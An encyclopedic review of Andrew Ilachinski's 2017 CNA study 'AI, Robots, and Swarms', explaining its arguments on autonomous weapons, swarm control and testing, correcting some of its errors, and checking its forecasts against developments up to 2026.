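# "AI, Robots, and Swarms": Andrew Ilachinski's 2017 CNA study of military AI and how its forecasts have fared

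## Why the study was written and what it set out to do (to January 2017)

*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017), by Andrew Ilachinski, is a long survey of artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons and robot swarms, and what they might mean for the US Department of Defense. A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate by local rules, with no central controller. Ilachinski, a physicist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that autonomous weapons were coming, that they would sometimes behave in ways nobody could predict, and that the department's procedures for buying and testing weapons were not ready for them.

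### CNA and Ilachinski

CNA takes its name from the Center for Naval Analyses, which does operations research for the US Navy, using mathematics to study how forces search, move and fight, and which equipment and tactics serve them best. CNA produced the study under contract N00014-11-D-0323, where the prefix N00014 is the code of the Office of Naval Research. Ilachinski finished the study in January 2017, and CNA publicised it on 7 June. That October he expanded the executive summary into a short stand-alone paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017).

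Ilachinski specialises in complex adaptive systems, whose many parts interact and adjust to each other, so the behaviour of the whole can't be predicted from the parts alone. According to his CNA staff profile, he developed two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare, ISAAC and EINSTein. In such a model, each simulated soldier follows a few local rules, such as how strongly to move towards friends, enemies or an objective. The programmer runs the simulation to see how the whole force behaves, without writing a battle plan. After years of watching simple rules produce surprising battles, he would probably look at a robot swarm differently from an engineer working to a specification. This background also shaped his recommendations, which included a study using agent-based models to work out how swarms behave.

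### Drones, offsets and a run of AI successes

The US military owned 163 unmanned aircraft in 2003 and close to 11,000 in 2013, when they made up 40 per cent of all its aircraft. It had bought most of the medium-sized and larger ones for Iraq and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone could shoot at them. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the Secretary of Defense, noted in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* that people still operated the vast majority of the department's robots and unmanned vehicles by remote control. Remote control looked fragile once the Pentagon turned its attention to the Asia-Pacific region and to opponents with modern air defences. A drone that depends on a distant pilot cannot finish its mission if the enemy cuts the satellite link, and Ilachinski counted freedom from that link among the main benefits of autonomy.

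The shift had a name, the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014. An offset strategy is a plan to gain an advantage over an enemy by being different from it, chiefly through technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the first to the 1950s, when President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet conventional forces. The second, in the 1970s, combined precision weapons with sophisticated reconnaissance. By 2014 rivals were catching up and US forces were shrinking. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, listed five building blocks for a third offset in December 2015:

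- autonomous systems that learn;
- machines that help people make decisions;
- wearable equipment that helps soldiers in the field;
- teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles;
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

The 2017 budget set aside $18 billion for the effort over five years, $3 billion of it for collaboration between people and machines.

Ilachinski often noted that companies and universities were now producing most of the technology the Pentagon wanted. For the earlier offsets, the Pentagon had largely paid for the development of stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and precision weapons itself. He cited forecasts that the world would spend over $43 billion a year on commercial and industrial robotics by 2018, compared with $7.5 billion on military robotics.

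Two developments in 2016 made the matter feel urgent. In June the Defense Science Board published its conclusion that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, and it urged the Pentagon to exploit the technology faster and to prepare for enemies who would do the same. AI researchers also made unusually rapid progress that year. Ilachinski opened his executive summary with ten of their results, including the victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol, a speech recogniser that matched people at conversational speech, a program that learned to find its way around the London Underground, and one that devised an encryption scheme its makers could not explain. He wrote that the difficulties such systems would bring with them into the military had directly inspired the study.

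### Two meanings of autonomy

Ilachinski defined an automated system as one that carries out a fixed set of scripted actions with little or no human involvement, usually in surroundings that do not change. An autonomous system composes and selects its own courses of action towards a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation, and it can respond to circumstances that nobody programmed or foresaw. The wording closely follows the Defense Science Board's. Under this strict definition of autonomy, Ilachinski classed self-driving cars and many existing weapons as automated, and he wrote of autonomous systems as not yet existing.

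He also used a second vocabulary, the Pentagon's, which sorts weapons by what the human operator does.

With a human *in* the loop, a person selects each target or group of targets and the weapon carries out the attack. For example, a soldier picks out a tank, and a fire-and-forget missile homes in on it without further help. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, works this way. At least 30 countries had supervised defensive systems by late 2016 and had aimed them only at objects such as missiles and aircraft.

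With a human *out of* the loop, nobody selects the target or supervises the weapon once it is active. Israel's Harpy circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one if it finds one. Ilachinski called it the only weapon of this type in operation, although three pages earlier he had listed it among the supervised weapons, apparently by mistake.

Ilachinski moved between the Pentagon's definition of autonomy and his own with little warning. The Harpy is fully autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because no person approves its target, but only automated under his because it follows preset criteria. As of 2017, autonomous weapons had therefore been in service for years by the Pentagon's definition, while nobody had built one by Ilachinski's.

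### Directive 3000.09 and a mistaken footnote

The Department of Defense set the rules for such weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2016 that the directive served as national policy by default because Congress had passed no law on the subject.

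Above all, it required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also set a strict standard for testing whether a weapon worked as specified and was fit for its purpose. Weapons had to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Testers had to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that nobody wrote into the rules of any part, and had to test again after any later change to the system.

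Under the directive, three classes of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that those on unmanned platforms would not pick new targets if they lost contact with the operator;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided that they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it.

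Anything else needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the requirements of that review, except the legal assessment, in cases of urgent military need.

Ilachinski wrote in footnote 25 that the directive "expressly prohibits use of lethal fully autonomous weapons", but the 2012 text contains no such prohibition. The senior review existed for weapons, including lethal autonomous ones, that fell outside the three listed classes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which covers the directive as later revised, responds to the same misconception in news reports by stating that US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of these weapons. Within a week of the directive's release, Gubrud (2012) had already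 read it correctly in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, taking it to presume that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under guidelines. Ilachinski repeated his claim of a prohibition later in the study and again in the October version.

The mistake probably comes from the list of three classes, which allows unsupervised weapons to use only non-lethal force. A reader who stops before the next paragraph, on senior approval, will think that unsupervised weapons are banned from using lethal force.

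The correction strengthens Ilachinski's case, because testing would hardly have mattered if the Pentagon had banned lethal autonomous weapons. The actual rules required three officials to be satisfied with the testing before such a weapon was fielded, and he argued that existing methods could not give them the evidence they needed.

### Goals, tenets and thesis

Ilachinski set out to identify the main technical issues and the gaps in analysis, provide a roadmap of opportunities and challenges, and recommend further studies. He based the work on three propositions, which he called tenets.

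The first concerns computing power, whose exponential growth might bring affordable machines level with the human brain, possibly within 10 to 15 years. He put the brain at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. A Chinese supercomputer had already reached about nine times that speed in 2016, but his point was about affordable machines, and in the October version he plotted the computing power that roughly $1,000 would buy.

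The second tenet was that AI confined to a narrow task, such as recognising images or speech or playing chess, already regularly outperformed people.

The third is about purchasing. The Pentagon still planned to spend $4.6 billion on drones in the 2017 fiscal year, but its purchases of what Ilachinski called medium-sized and larger aircraft had fallen from 1,211 in 2012 to 54 in 2014 and 31 in 2017. He attributed the fall to the existing fleet now meeting the demand created by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and to industry having developed most of the drones' technology before the military recognised its use and bought it in quantity. The figures include the RQ-11 Raven, which his own table puts in the lightest class, under 20 pounds, so they are a poor guide to how many large drones the Pentagon was buying.

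His core thesis was that these tenets together offered an "enormous opportunity" for military operations research. Analysts could explain the new technologies to the Pentagon by building classifications and conceptual frameworks for them. They could also act as impartial go-betweens for the armed forces and the technology industry, and invent better ways to measure how well increasingly autonomous systems perform.

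The thesis is convenient for CNA, which sells operations research. That does not make it false, but the tenets only partly support it. They support the view that the technology was advancing quickly and largely outside military control, but not that analysts were the right people to close the gap. Brain-sized computers have little bearing on that second claim, and Ilachinski himself wrote that nothing magical happens when a machine reaches the brain's speed.

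### A survey with a borrowed picture of the future

Ilachinski called the study exploratory and hoped that people would use it as a sourcebook. It has more than 725 footnotes. The chapters cover AI, complex adaptive systems, robotic swarms and autonomy, and the contents list shows no chapter of written-out scenarios. The conclusions end with ten recommended studies, on subjects from new testing standards to wargames and the cyber weaknesses of autonomous systems. Ilachinski was certain that robotic warfare was coming, and wrote that the open question was "when and in what form". He was equally firm that "no one can predict" the course of AI itself, and he offered few dated forecasts that could be checked.

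The nearest he came to a picture of the future was a table that he took, with credit, from the Defense Science Board. It sorts the abilities of autonomous systems into four functions and three periods. These are some of its entries:

| Function | Available today | Likely in the near term | Possible in the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Object recognition | Perception integrated with motor skills | Scene understanding, fine touch |
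| Think and decide | Rule-based decisions on specific tasks, learning from training data | Learning by doing and watching, transparent decision logic | General-purpose reasoning, judgement, intuition |
| Act | Route-finding, endurance | Obstacle avoidance, dexterity | Movement through dense, changing surroundings |
| Team | Rule-based coordination of several platforms | Natural language processing, provably correct emergent behaviour | Understanding of intent, fully adaptive coordination |

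The table gives no years for "near term" or "long term", and Ilachinski described it as a notional placeholder for the kinds of considerations planners would have to weigh. The study took its outlook from the Defense Science Board, which had finished gathering information in August 2015, before any of the 2016 AI successes that the study opens with.

The Board thought that "provably correct emergent behavior" was likely in the near term, but Ilachinski regarded unanticipated emergent behaviour as a virtual certainty in sufficiently complex systems and doubted that existing tests could deal with it.

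## Why the study expected autonomous weapons to surprise their operators (the 2017 argument)

Ilachinski argued that autonomous weapons were nearly certain to surprise their operators. He began with the neural network that might steer a weapon, then considered the vehicle, the swarm it belonged to, and the tests that should catch faults in all of them. In his October paper for CNA (2017), he lists the "fundamental unpredictability" of autonomous systems, and people's failure to appreciate it, among four gaps in the Pentagon's preparations.

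### AlphaGo's unexplained move

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough, so there are no written rules that someone could look up afterwards. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so strange that, in Ilachinski's account, Lee left the room for 15 minutes to recover his composure. AlphaGo's programmers could see the move but could not read the reason for it from the weights. Such a surprise does no harm in a board game, but Ilachinski asked how testers could make sure that a weapon running similar software would not do something equally unexpected on a mission.

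He generalized the example into a "fundamental tradeoff" in which either an AI system reaches a given level of performance or people can understand how it does so. He also proposed a sign that the Pentagon had entered what he called the Robotic Age: the first time a weapon's action stunned its operator as much as that move had stunned Lee.

Lee's surprise is a poor comparison for an operator's, because Lee was AlphaGo's opponent and its makers wanted it to play moves he would not foresee. An operator's surprise could just as well come from a malfunction as from a clever decision by the weapon. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an evaluation function that people had largely written by hand. Ilachinski noted that one of its designers later attributed a move that had unsettled Kasparov to a programming bug.

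Ilachinski also misdescribed how AlphaGo chose its moves. He wrote that it "does not use look-ahead search" and that it evaluated each position as a single pattern. In the 2016 paper he cited, which has "tree search" in its title, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that one network identified promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo used both to explore thousands of possible continuations, then played the move it had explored most often.

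The error matters because a search leaves a record of which continuations the program examined and how it rated them. Engineers can inspect that record even if they can't say why the networks produced those ratings. Silver told *Wired* after the match that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the famous move at one in 10,000, and that looking ahead had led the program to play it anyway. His account partly explains the move, which is more than Ilachinski thought possible.

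Later research has weakened his trade-off further. One of his footnotes mentions a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for training text-reading networks to give reasons for their classifications. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have since examined AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. They came to understand the program better without making it play worse. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar chess concepts in its internal activity. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar ideas from it and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related puzzles.

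Researchers still only partly understand how neural networks work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced a language model's internal steps and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These partial results make the choice between performance and understanding less stark than Ilachinski made it. But his practical worry remains, because weapons testers would need far more insight to know before a mission how a network will respond to new inputs.

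### The panda and the gibbon

Networks also make mistakes that no person would make. In Ilachinski's example, a network labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. When someone adds a faint pattern to the image, people still see a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the example, calculated the added pattern, though Ilachinski called it random. For every pixel value, they worked out whether a slight increase or decrease would add to the network's error, then shifted the value by the same tiny amount in that direction. A single shift has no visible effect, but a great many shifts that all add to the error can change the label. Random noise of the same strength would usually not change it.

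These blind spots are therefore dangerous mainly because an enemy can exploit them. Ilachinski recognized this danger and saw that US forces could exploit the same weakness in others' systems. He also noted that an altered image often fools networks with different designs or training data, so an attacker can work out the pattern on their own network without access to the one in the weapon.

### The vehicle as a complex adaptive system

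Besides an image classifier, an autonomous vehicle has sensors and software that maps the surroundings, plans a route, controls movement and perhaps aims a weapon. Each part feeds others, and the vehicle's movements change what its sensors pick up next. Ilachinski therefore classed even an autonomous vehicle operating alone as a complex adaptive system and expected emergent behaviour from it.

He used a simple mathematical system called rule 110 to show how little a system's rules may reveal about its behaviour. It consists of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a cell turns white if it and both its neighbours have the same colour, or if its left neighbour is the only black cell of the three. Otherwise it turns black. These rules produce intricate moving structures from a random starting row. Mathematicians have proved that, with the right starting row, rule 110 can carry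 out any computation that a computer can. It follows from a theorem about computers that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out, so one has to run it and see.

The example proves less about weapons than it seems to. As Ilachinski conceded in a footnote, the result strictly holds only for a row that can grow without limit, and real machines are finite. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every starting pattern. Engineers can still prove particular facts about a particular system, especially one they have kept simple for that purpose. Rule 110 shows that short rules don't guarantee predictable behaviour, but whether a given weapon is unpredictable depends on its design.

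In a paper for the British think tank Chatham House that same month, Cummings (2017) also urged caution, but because people outperformed computers at any task that required judgement under significant uncertainty. Progress in AI can make that argument outdated, but it does not refute Ilachinski's, because he expected systems to become harder to predict and control as they became more capable.

### Normal accidents

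Ilachinski drew on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain what happens when such systems fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because small faults combine in ways nobody imagined. Ilachinski quoted Perrow's example of a DC-10 airliner that crashed at Chicago in 1979. An engine assembly broke away from the left wing, which caused flaps on the wing's front edge to retract and disabled two warnings, one about the flaps and one about an approaching stall. According to the accident investigators, a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these problems, but together they left the pilots too little chance to recognise and prevent the stall.

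Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. He called interactions linear if they are familiar and easy to follow, and complex if they are unplanned and hard to see. Coupling is loose if there is slack between one event and the next, and tight if a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The examples in the table are his.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
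|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Staff can isolate a failed part and carry on (assembly lines) | Failures are predictable but leave little time, so designers must build in the remedies (dams) |
| **Complex interactions** | Unplanned things happen, but people have time to find a way round them (universities) | Faults combine unexpectedly and spread fast (nuclear power stations) |

Ilachinski called autonomous weapons "inarguably" complex and tightly coupled systems, in which surprises and accidents "will inevitably occur over a long enough period of time". Paul Scharre had applied the theory to these weapons a year earlier in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Ilachinski drew on that report for the hazards specific to war, including hacking, false signals and the unforeseen ways two sides' systems may react to each other. Ilachinski's list of past failures includes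 a civilian case of very tight coupling, the stock market crash of May 2010. A large investor's program sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own sales helped raise that volume.

"Inarguably" is too strong, since coupling is partly a design choice. A drone that circles until a person confirms its target has slack that a fully automatic one lacks. Ilachinski also changed Perrow's meaning of "linear" to the mathematical one, where a small disturbance has a proportionately small effect. Perrow was concerned with what operators can see and understand. Better displays, training and interpretability tools could help them see and understand more.

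The best-known reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which seemed prone to frequent disasters but had very few. They credited backups for people as well as equipment, constant training, close attention to small errors, and a readiness to let whoever is nearest the problem decide. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Scott Sagan responded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by describing a series of near-accidents involving US nuclear weapons, whose custodians had seemed just as reliable.

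The two camps disagree less than it appears, because an accident can be inevitable but rare. Suppose a weapon goes badly wrong once in 100,000 missions on average. The chance of at least one such accident is about 1 per cent over 1,000 missions and 63 per cent over 100,000. Perrow would be right that an accident will eventually happen, but a commander might still accept the risk. However, the habits of a carrier crew are hard to transfer to autonomous weapons, because they depend on people having time to notice a problem and on years of practice with equipment that changes little. The same software fault can also be present in every copy of a weapon.

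*Machine Failing* (2024) rejects both schools as explanations of military software accidents. One of its cases is a Patriot air defence battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991, which then killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, with a tiny rounding error in each count. After 100 hours without a restart, the clock was off by about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but engineers understood the cause and had a fix. *Machine Failing* blames the distance between the Army's users and the software contractors, and it extends the argument to the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Ilachinski had listed the *Vincennes* among his examples of system failure.

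This is a good objection to fatalism but a weaker one to Ilachinski's recommendations, because he also complained that weapons designers worked separately from the people who plan how the weapons are used.

### Flocks without a leader

A swarm adds interactions between vehicles to those inside each one. The standard illustration is Boids, a simulated flock of birds that Craig Reynolds created in the 1980s. Each bird follows three rules:

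1. Move towards the centre of the birds nearby.
2. Keep a minimum distance from them and from everything else.
3. Match their velocity.

Although none of the rules refers to a flock, scattered simulated birds gather into one, turn together, split around an obstacle and rejoin on the far side. Ilachinski had used the same rules as the core of his combat models. In 2014 a team at Eötvös University in Hungary flew a flock of real multi-rotor drones outdoors with no central computer. The team had to deal with satellite positioning errors, slow reactions and unreliable radio, none of which affects simulated birds.

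Reynolds started with rules and watched what happened, but a military designer has to start with a desired group behaviour, such as searching an area evenly, and find rules that produce it. Ilachinski reported that no general method existed for this. Since the behaviour comes from the interactions, a designer usually has to run a set of rules to find out what it does, and the number of candidates is enormous. Rule 110 is one of 256 possible rules for cells that respond to themselves and one neighbour on each side. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules if each cell also responds to a second neighbour on each side.

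Most designers therefore adjust the rules by trial and error until the swarm seems to behave as intended. Others use software to search for rules. In reinforcement learning, the robots try different actions and receive rewards, but it is hard to tell how much each robot contributed to a group's success. Evolutionary methods create new rules from the best of the old ones, but may never find a good set. Neither approach can cover every situation the swarm might meet.

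### One operator, many robots

A swarm operator's workload depends on how the robots' tasks relate to each other. Ilachinski described this with notation borrowed from computer science, with *n* as the number of robots.

If the robots work independently, as in some search and rescue missions, the effort of controlling them grows in proportion to their number (O(*n*)). An operator who must give each robot 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes can handle 20 of them, and 40 robots need two operators. If the robots' actions depend on each other, the effort grows faster than their number. Ten robots form 45 pairs whose members might get in each other's way, and 100 robots form 4,950. In one experiment Ilachinski cited, people directing robots that cooperated to push boxes soon had little time for anything else.

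The operator's effort stays the same at any swarm size, or O(1), only if the operator can command the swarm as a single unit, for instance by marking an area to search. All four control methods that Ilachinski described are meant to achieve this. An operator can switch between built-in behaviours, set goals and limits, call a prepared plan as a football coach calls a play, or work through a software agent that represents the swarm. The operator can also steer one robot that the others follow, or one that they flee from, which is useful for splitting a group.

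An order that works at one moment may break the swarm apart at another, depending on what the robots are doing when it arrives. Ilachinski found no validated scheme for flexibly controlling robot teams of any size. An operator saves effort by not attending to individual robots. In an armed swarm, this probably means that the easier the swarm is to command, the less the operator knows about what each robot is about to attack, though Ilachinski did not spell this out.

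### Why testing cannot cover everything

If each robot can be in *k* states, *n* robots can be in *k<sup>n</sup>* combinations of states. Ten robots with ten states each have 10 billion combinations, which a computer could check in under three hours at a million per second. With 20 robots, it would need about three million years. Real robots have far more than ten states, and testers would also have to vary the weather, the terrain, the enemy and the order of events. Ilachinski concluded that exhaustive testing was impossible. Weapons that learn are even harder to test, because their behavior may change after they pass. He wanted periodic retesting but could not say how often.

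The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to ordinary software, which engineers almost never test exhaustively. If the robots did not affect each other, testers could check 20 robots with ten states each one at a time, in 200 checks. Where parts interact, engineers test a sample and assume that similar situations will turn out similarly. The panda example shows why this is risky with neural networks, which can give different labels to two images that look identical. This sensitivity to small changes is a better reason to distrust the usual tests than the number of combinations.

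Statistical methods don't solve the testing problem either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 100,000 missions, testers need about 300,000 test missions without a failure. The test missions must also resemble the real ones, and in war the enemy partly determines the conditions.

Designers could limit what a weapon can do without predicting everything it will do. A Pentagon working group, whose 2015 plan Ilachinski summarised, wanted software that monitors a system as it runs and provably keeps it within a set of allowed behaviours. This suits limits that a simple program can check, such as a map boundary or a shut-off time. It offers much less protection against attacking the wrong people, because the monitor would have to recognise them, and the networks are weakest at recognition.

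As a remedy, Ilachinski recommended drawing new testing standards from the "development and accreditation practices" of researchers who build agent-based models. Yet earlier in the study he had called validation of such models "less than satisfactory, at best", with each developer using their own version of whatever technique seemed suitable. The most promising technique he described there was to check whether two models give the same results, but they can both be wrong if they share a false assumption.

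Testers could use these models to find failures by running a simulated swarm through thousands of situations and looking for the ones in which it misbehaves. But Directive 3000.09 required evidence that the weapon would work as anticipated, and a simulation can provide that only if someone has already validated it.

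## What the study forecast for AI and the Pentagon, and what followed (2017 to 2026)

Few forecasts in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* can be checked, and Ilachinski took several of those from banks and market researchers. He had better evidence for his account of the Pentagon's slowness.

### Computing power to match a brain

Ilachinski forecast that affordable computers would match the speed of the brain, about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, between 2027 and 2032. The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight had already passed that speed in 2016, but it cost about $270 million, so whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as affordable. It also depends on how precise the operations must be, because AI chips gain much of their speed by working with very rough numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, which is enough to run many neural networks but not to simulate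 the weather.

| Machine | Price | 4-bit operations a second | 64-bit operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight (2016) | about $270 million | not built for them | 9.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip (in volume from 2025) | $30,000 to $40,000 | 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card (2025) | $2,000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

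The 4-bit figures are half of those Nvidia advertises, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

In 4-bit arithmetic, the B200 almost reached the target two years before the earliest date, for the price of a car. In 64-bit arithmetic, which was used for the supercomputer's record, it is about 250 times too slow. By Ilachinski's measure of what $1,000 buys, the RTX 5090 provides about a twelfth of the target even in 4-bit arithmetic, and the computing power available for that sum would have to double roughly every two years to reach the target by 2032. Electricity is a further obstacle for weapons. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a brain, so few small drones could carry the chip.

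The target itself is a guess. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough, but he found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible.

AI companies did not wait for brain-speed machines to become cheap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. A single machine running at the brain speed Ilachinski used would have needed more than 60 years. OpenAI did it in months by running thousands of chips at once, so the total computing power a company could afford mattered much more than the price of a single brain-speed machine.

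### From seconds to hours

Ilachinski wrote that the AI of 2017 could probably automate a specific task if a person needed only seconds to do it. He included Go, reasoning that one glance at the board gives a player all the information needed for a move. He thought AI was much weaker at open-ended reasoning, especially abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation from indirect evidence, as a doctor does from symptoms. His main example of a program that could do some of this was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A core team of 20 had spent about four years building it. To adapt it to medicine, IBM's researchers had to supply new content, practice questions and rules for scoring the answers.

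This was a fair description of 2017, but it soon went out of date. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated this at about two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about an hour for the best model of March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

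The limit in Ilachinski's rule of thumb has therefore risen from seconds to about 100,000 seconds, at least for software. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and these results come from tasks with checkable answers. A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer, who can try again, but a weapon's first attempt usually can't be undone. The time horizon is also weak evidence of whether a drone can recognise a surrendering soldier. Still, Ilachinski's description of open-ended reasoning as a general weakness of AI no longer holds.

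### Factory robots and commercial AI

Near the start of the study, Ilachinski repeated a projection by Bank of America Merrill Lynch that robots and other smart machines would perform 45 per cent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from about 10 per cent. The Boston Consulting Group had started from the same 10 per cent in 2015 and expected only about 25 per cent.

The 45 per cent figure was almost certainly far too high, though it is hard to check directly because nobody counts factory tasks worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics found 74 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2016 and 162 in 2023. The share of tasks done by robots could have risen faster than the number of robots if each robot did more, but to reach 45 per cent it would have had to rise more than fourfold while the density of robots roughly doubled.

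The same bank expected the whole AI market to reach $127 billion by 2025, which was probably much too low. Nvidia alone took in about $115 billion from data centres in the year to January 2025, mostly by selling AI chips. Ilachinski repeated both figures without comment.

Ilachinski was right that industry would lead in AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI it had not developed itself. He mainly expected trouble because industry and the Pentagon move at different speeds and because soldiers and engineers misunderstand each other, but some companies also objected to the work itself. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous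 weapons, arguing that they were not reliable enough, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Ilachinski listed Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook among the signatories of a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, an early sign that some in industry objected to such weapons. Yet he recommended that analysts act as go-betweens for the Pentagon and industry, which helps little when the two sides understand each other but disagree.

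### Four gaps in the Pentagon's preparations

Ilachinski summed up the Pentagon's unreadiness in four gaps:

- Companies and universities were innovating faster than the Pentagon's buying process could follow.
- The Pentagon underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are, and its tests could not provide the evidence that its own directive required.
- There was no agreed framework for describing autonomy, or for working out how far an operator should trust a system.
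- Designers worked separately from the people who plan operations, and planners gave unmanned systems roles designed around people, with all of people's limits.

Ilachinski backed up the complaint about speed with figures that the Defense Science Board published in 2009. On average, the Pentagon took 91 months, just over seven and a half years, to get from comparing ways to meet a military need (an "analysis of alternatives") to having a unit able to use the result (a first operational capability). Information technology projects took 81 months. His timeline also showed staff changing jobs every three years and technology turning over about every two, so a typical project would outlast two sets of managers and three generations of technology. An 81-month project begun the day OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would reach soldiers in August 2029.

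The figures were already eight years old in 2017, and they describe average programmes. Ilachinski acknowledged that the armed forces had set up rapid-buying offices to bypass the main process, though he thought that process had hardly changed.

### Faster ways to buy

One of those workarounds was the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon had opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology. Ilachinski was unsure whether it would survive the change of president in 2017. It did, and in 2018 the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from its name. Its budget grew from the $45 million he reported for 2017 to nearly $1 billion in 2024.

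In 2020 the Pentagon also reorganised its buying rules into six pathways. The software pathway requires a programme to show that its product works within a year of first spending money on it. Hegseth made this the preferred route for software in March 2025. Ilachinski had described a similar proposal from the think tank CNAS for extra routes to buy commercial technology. The reforms suggest that he had identified a real problem, though many others had seen it too, and Congress had been pressing for faster purchases since 2009.

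Large weapons programmes have not sped up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in June 2025 that major programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average from their formal start to a first capability. This figure covers only the largest programmes and measures from a different starting point, so it doesn't show that the time has risen from 91 months to 144. It does suggest that the Pentagon has created faster alternatives to the old process without fixing it.

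### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Replicator was the most direct test of whether the Pentagon could buy autonomous systems quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, chiefly to offset China's advantage in numbers. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems, according to news reports. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

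Hundreds of systems in two years was quick compared with 91 months, but well short of what was promised. Replicator also relied partly on systems that companies had already developed, such as AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, so it could skip the slow early stages Ilachinski complained about.

Hegseth then pushed for larger numbers of drones. In July 2025 he told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. The Drone Dominance Program followed in December, with about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones over roughly two years. People fly most drones of this kind by remote control, so the programme reflects a change in purchasing more than an advance in autonomy.

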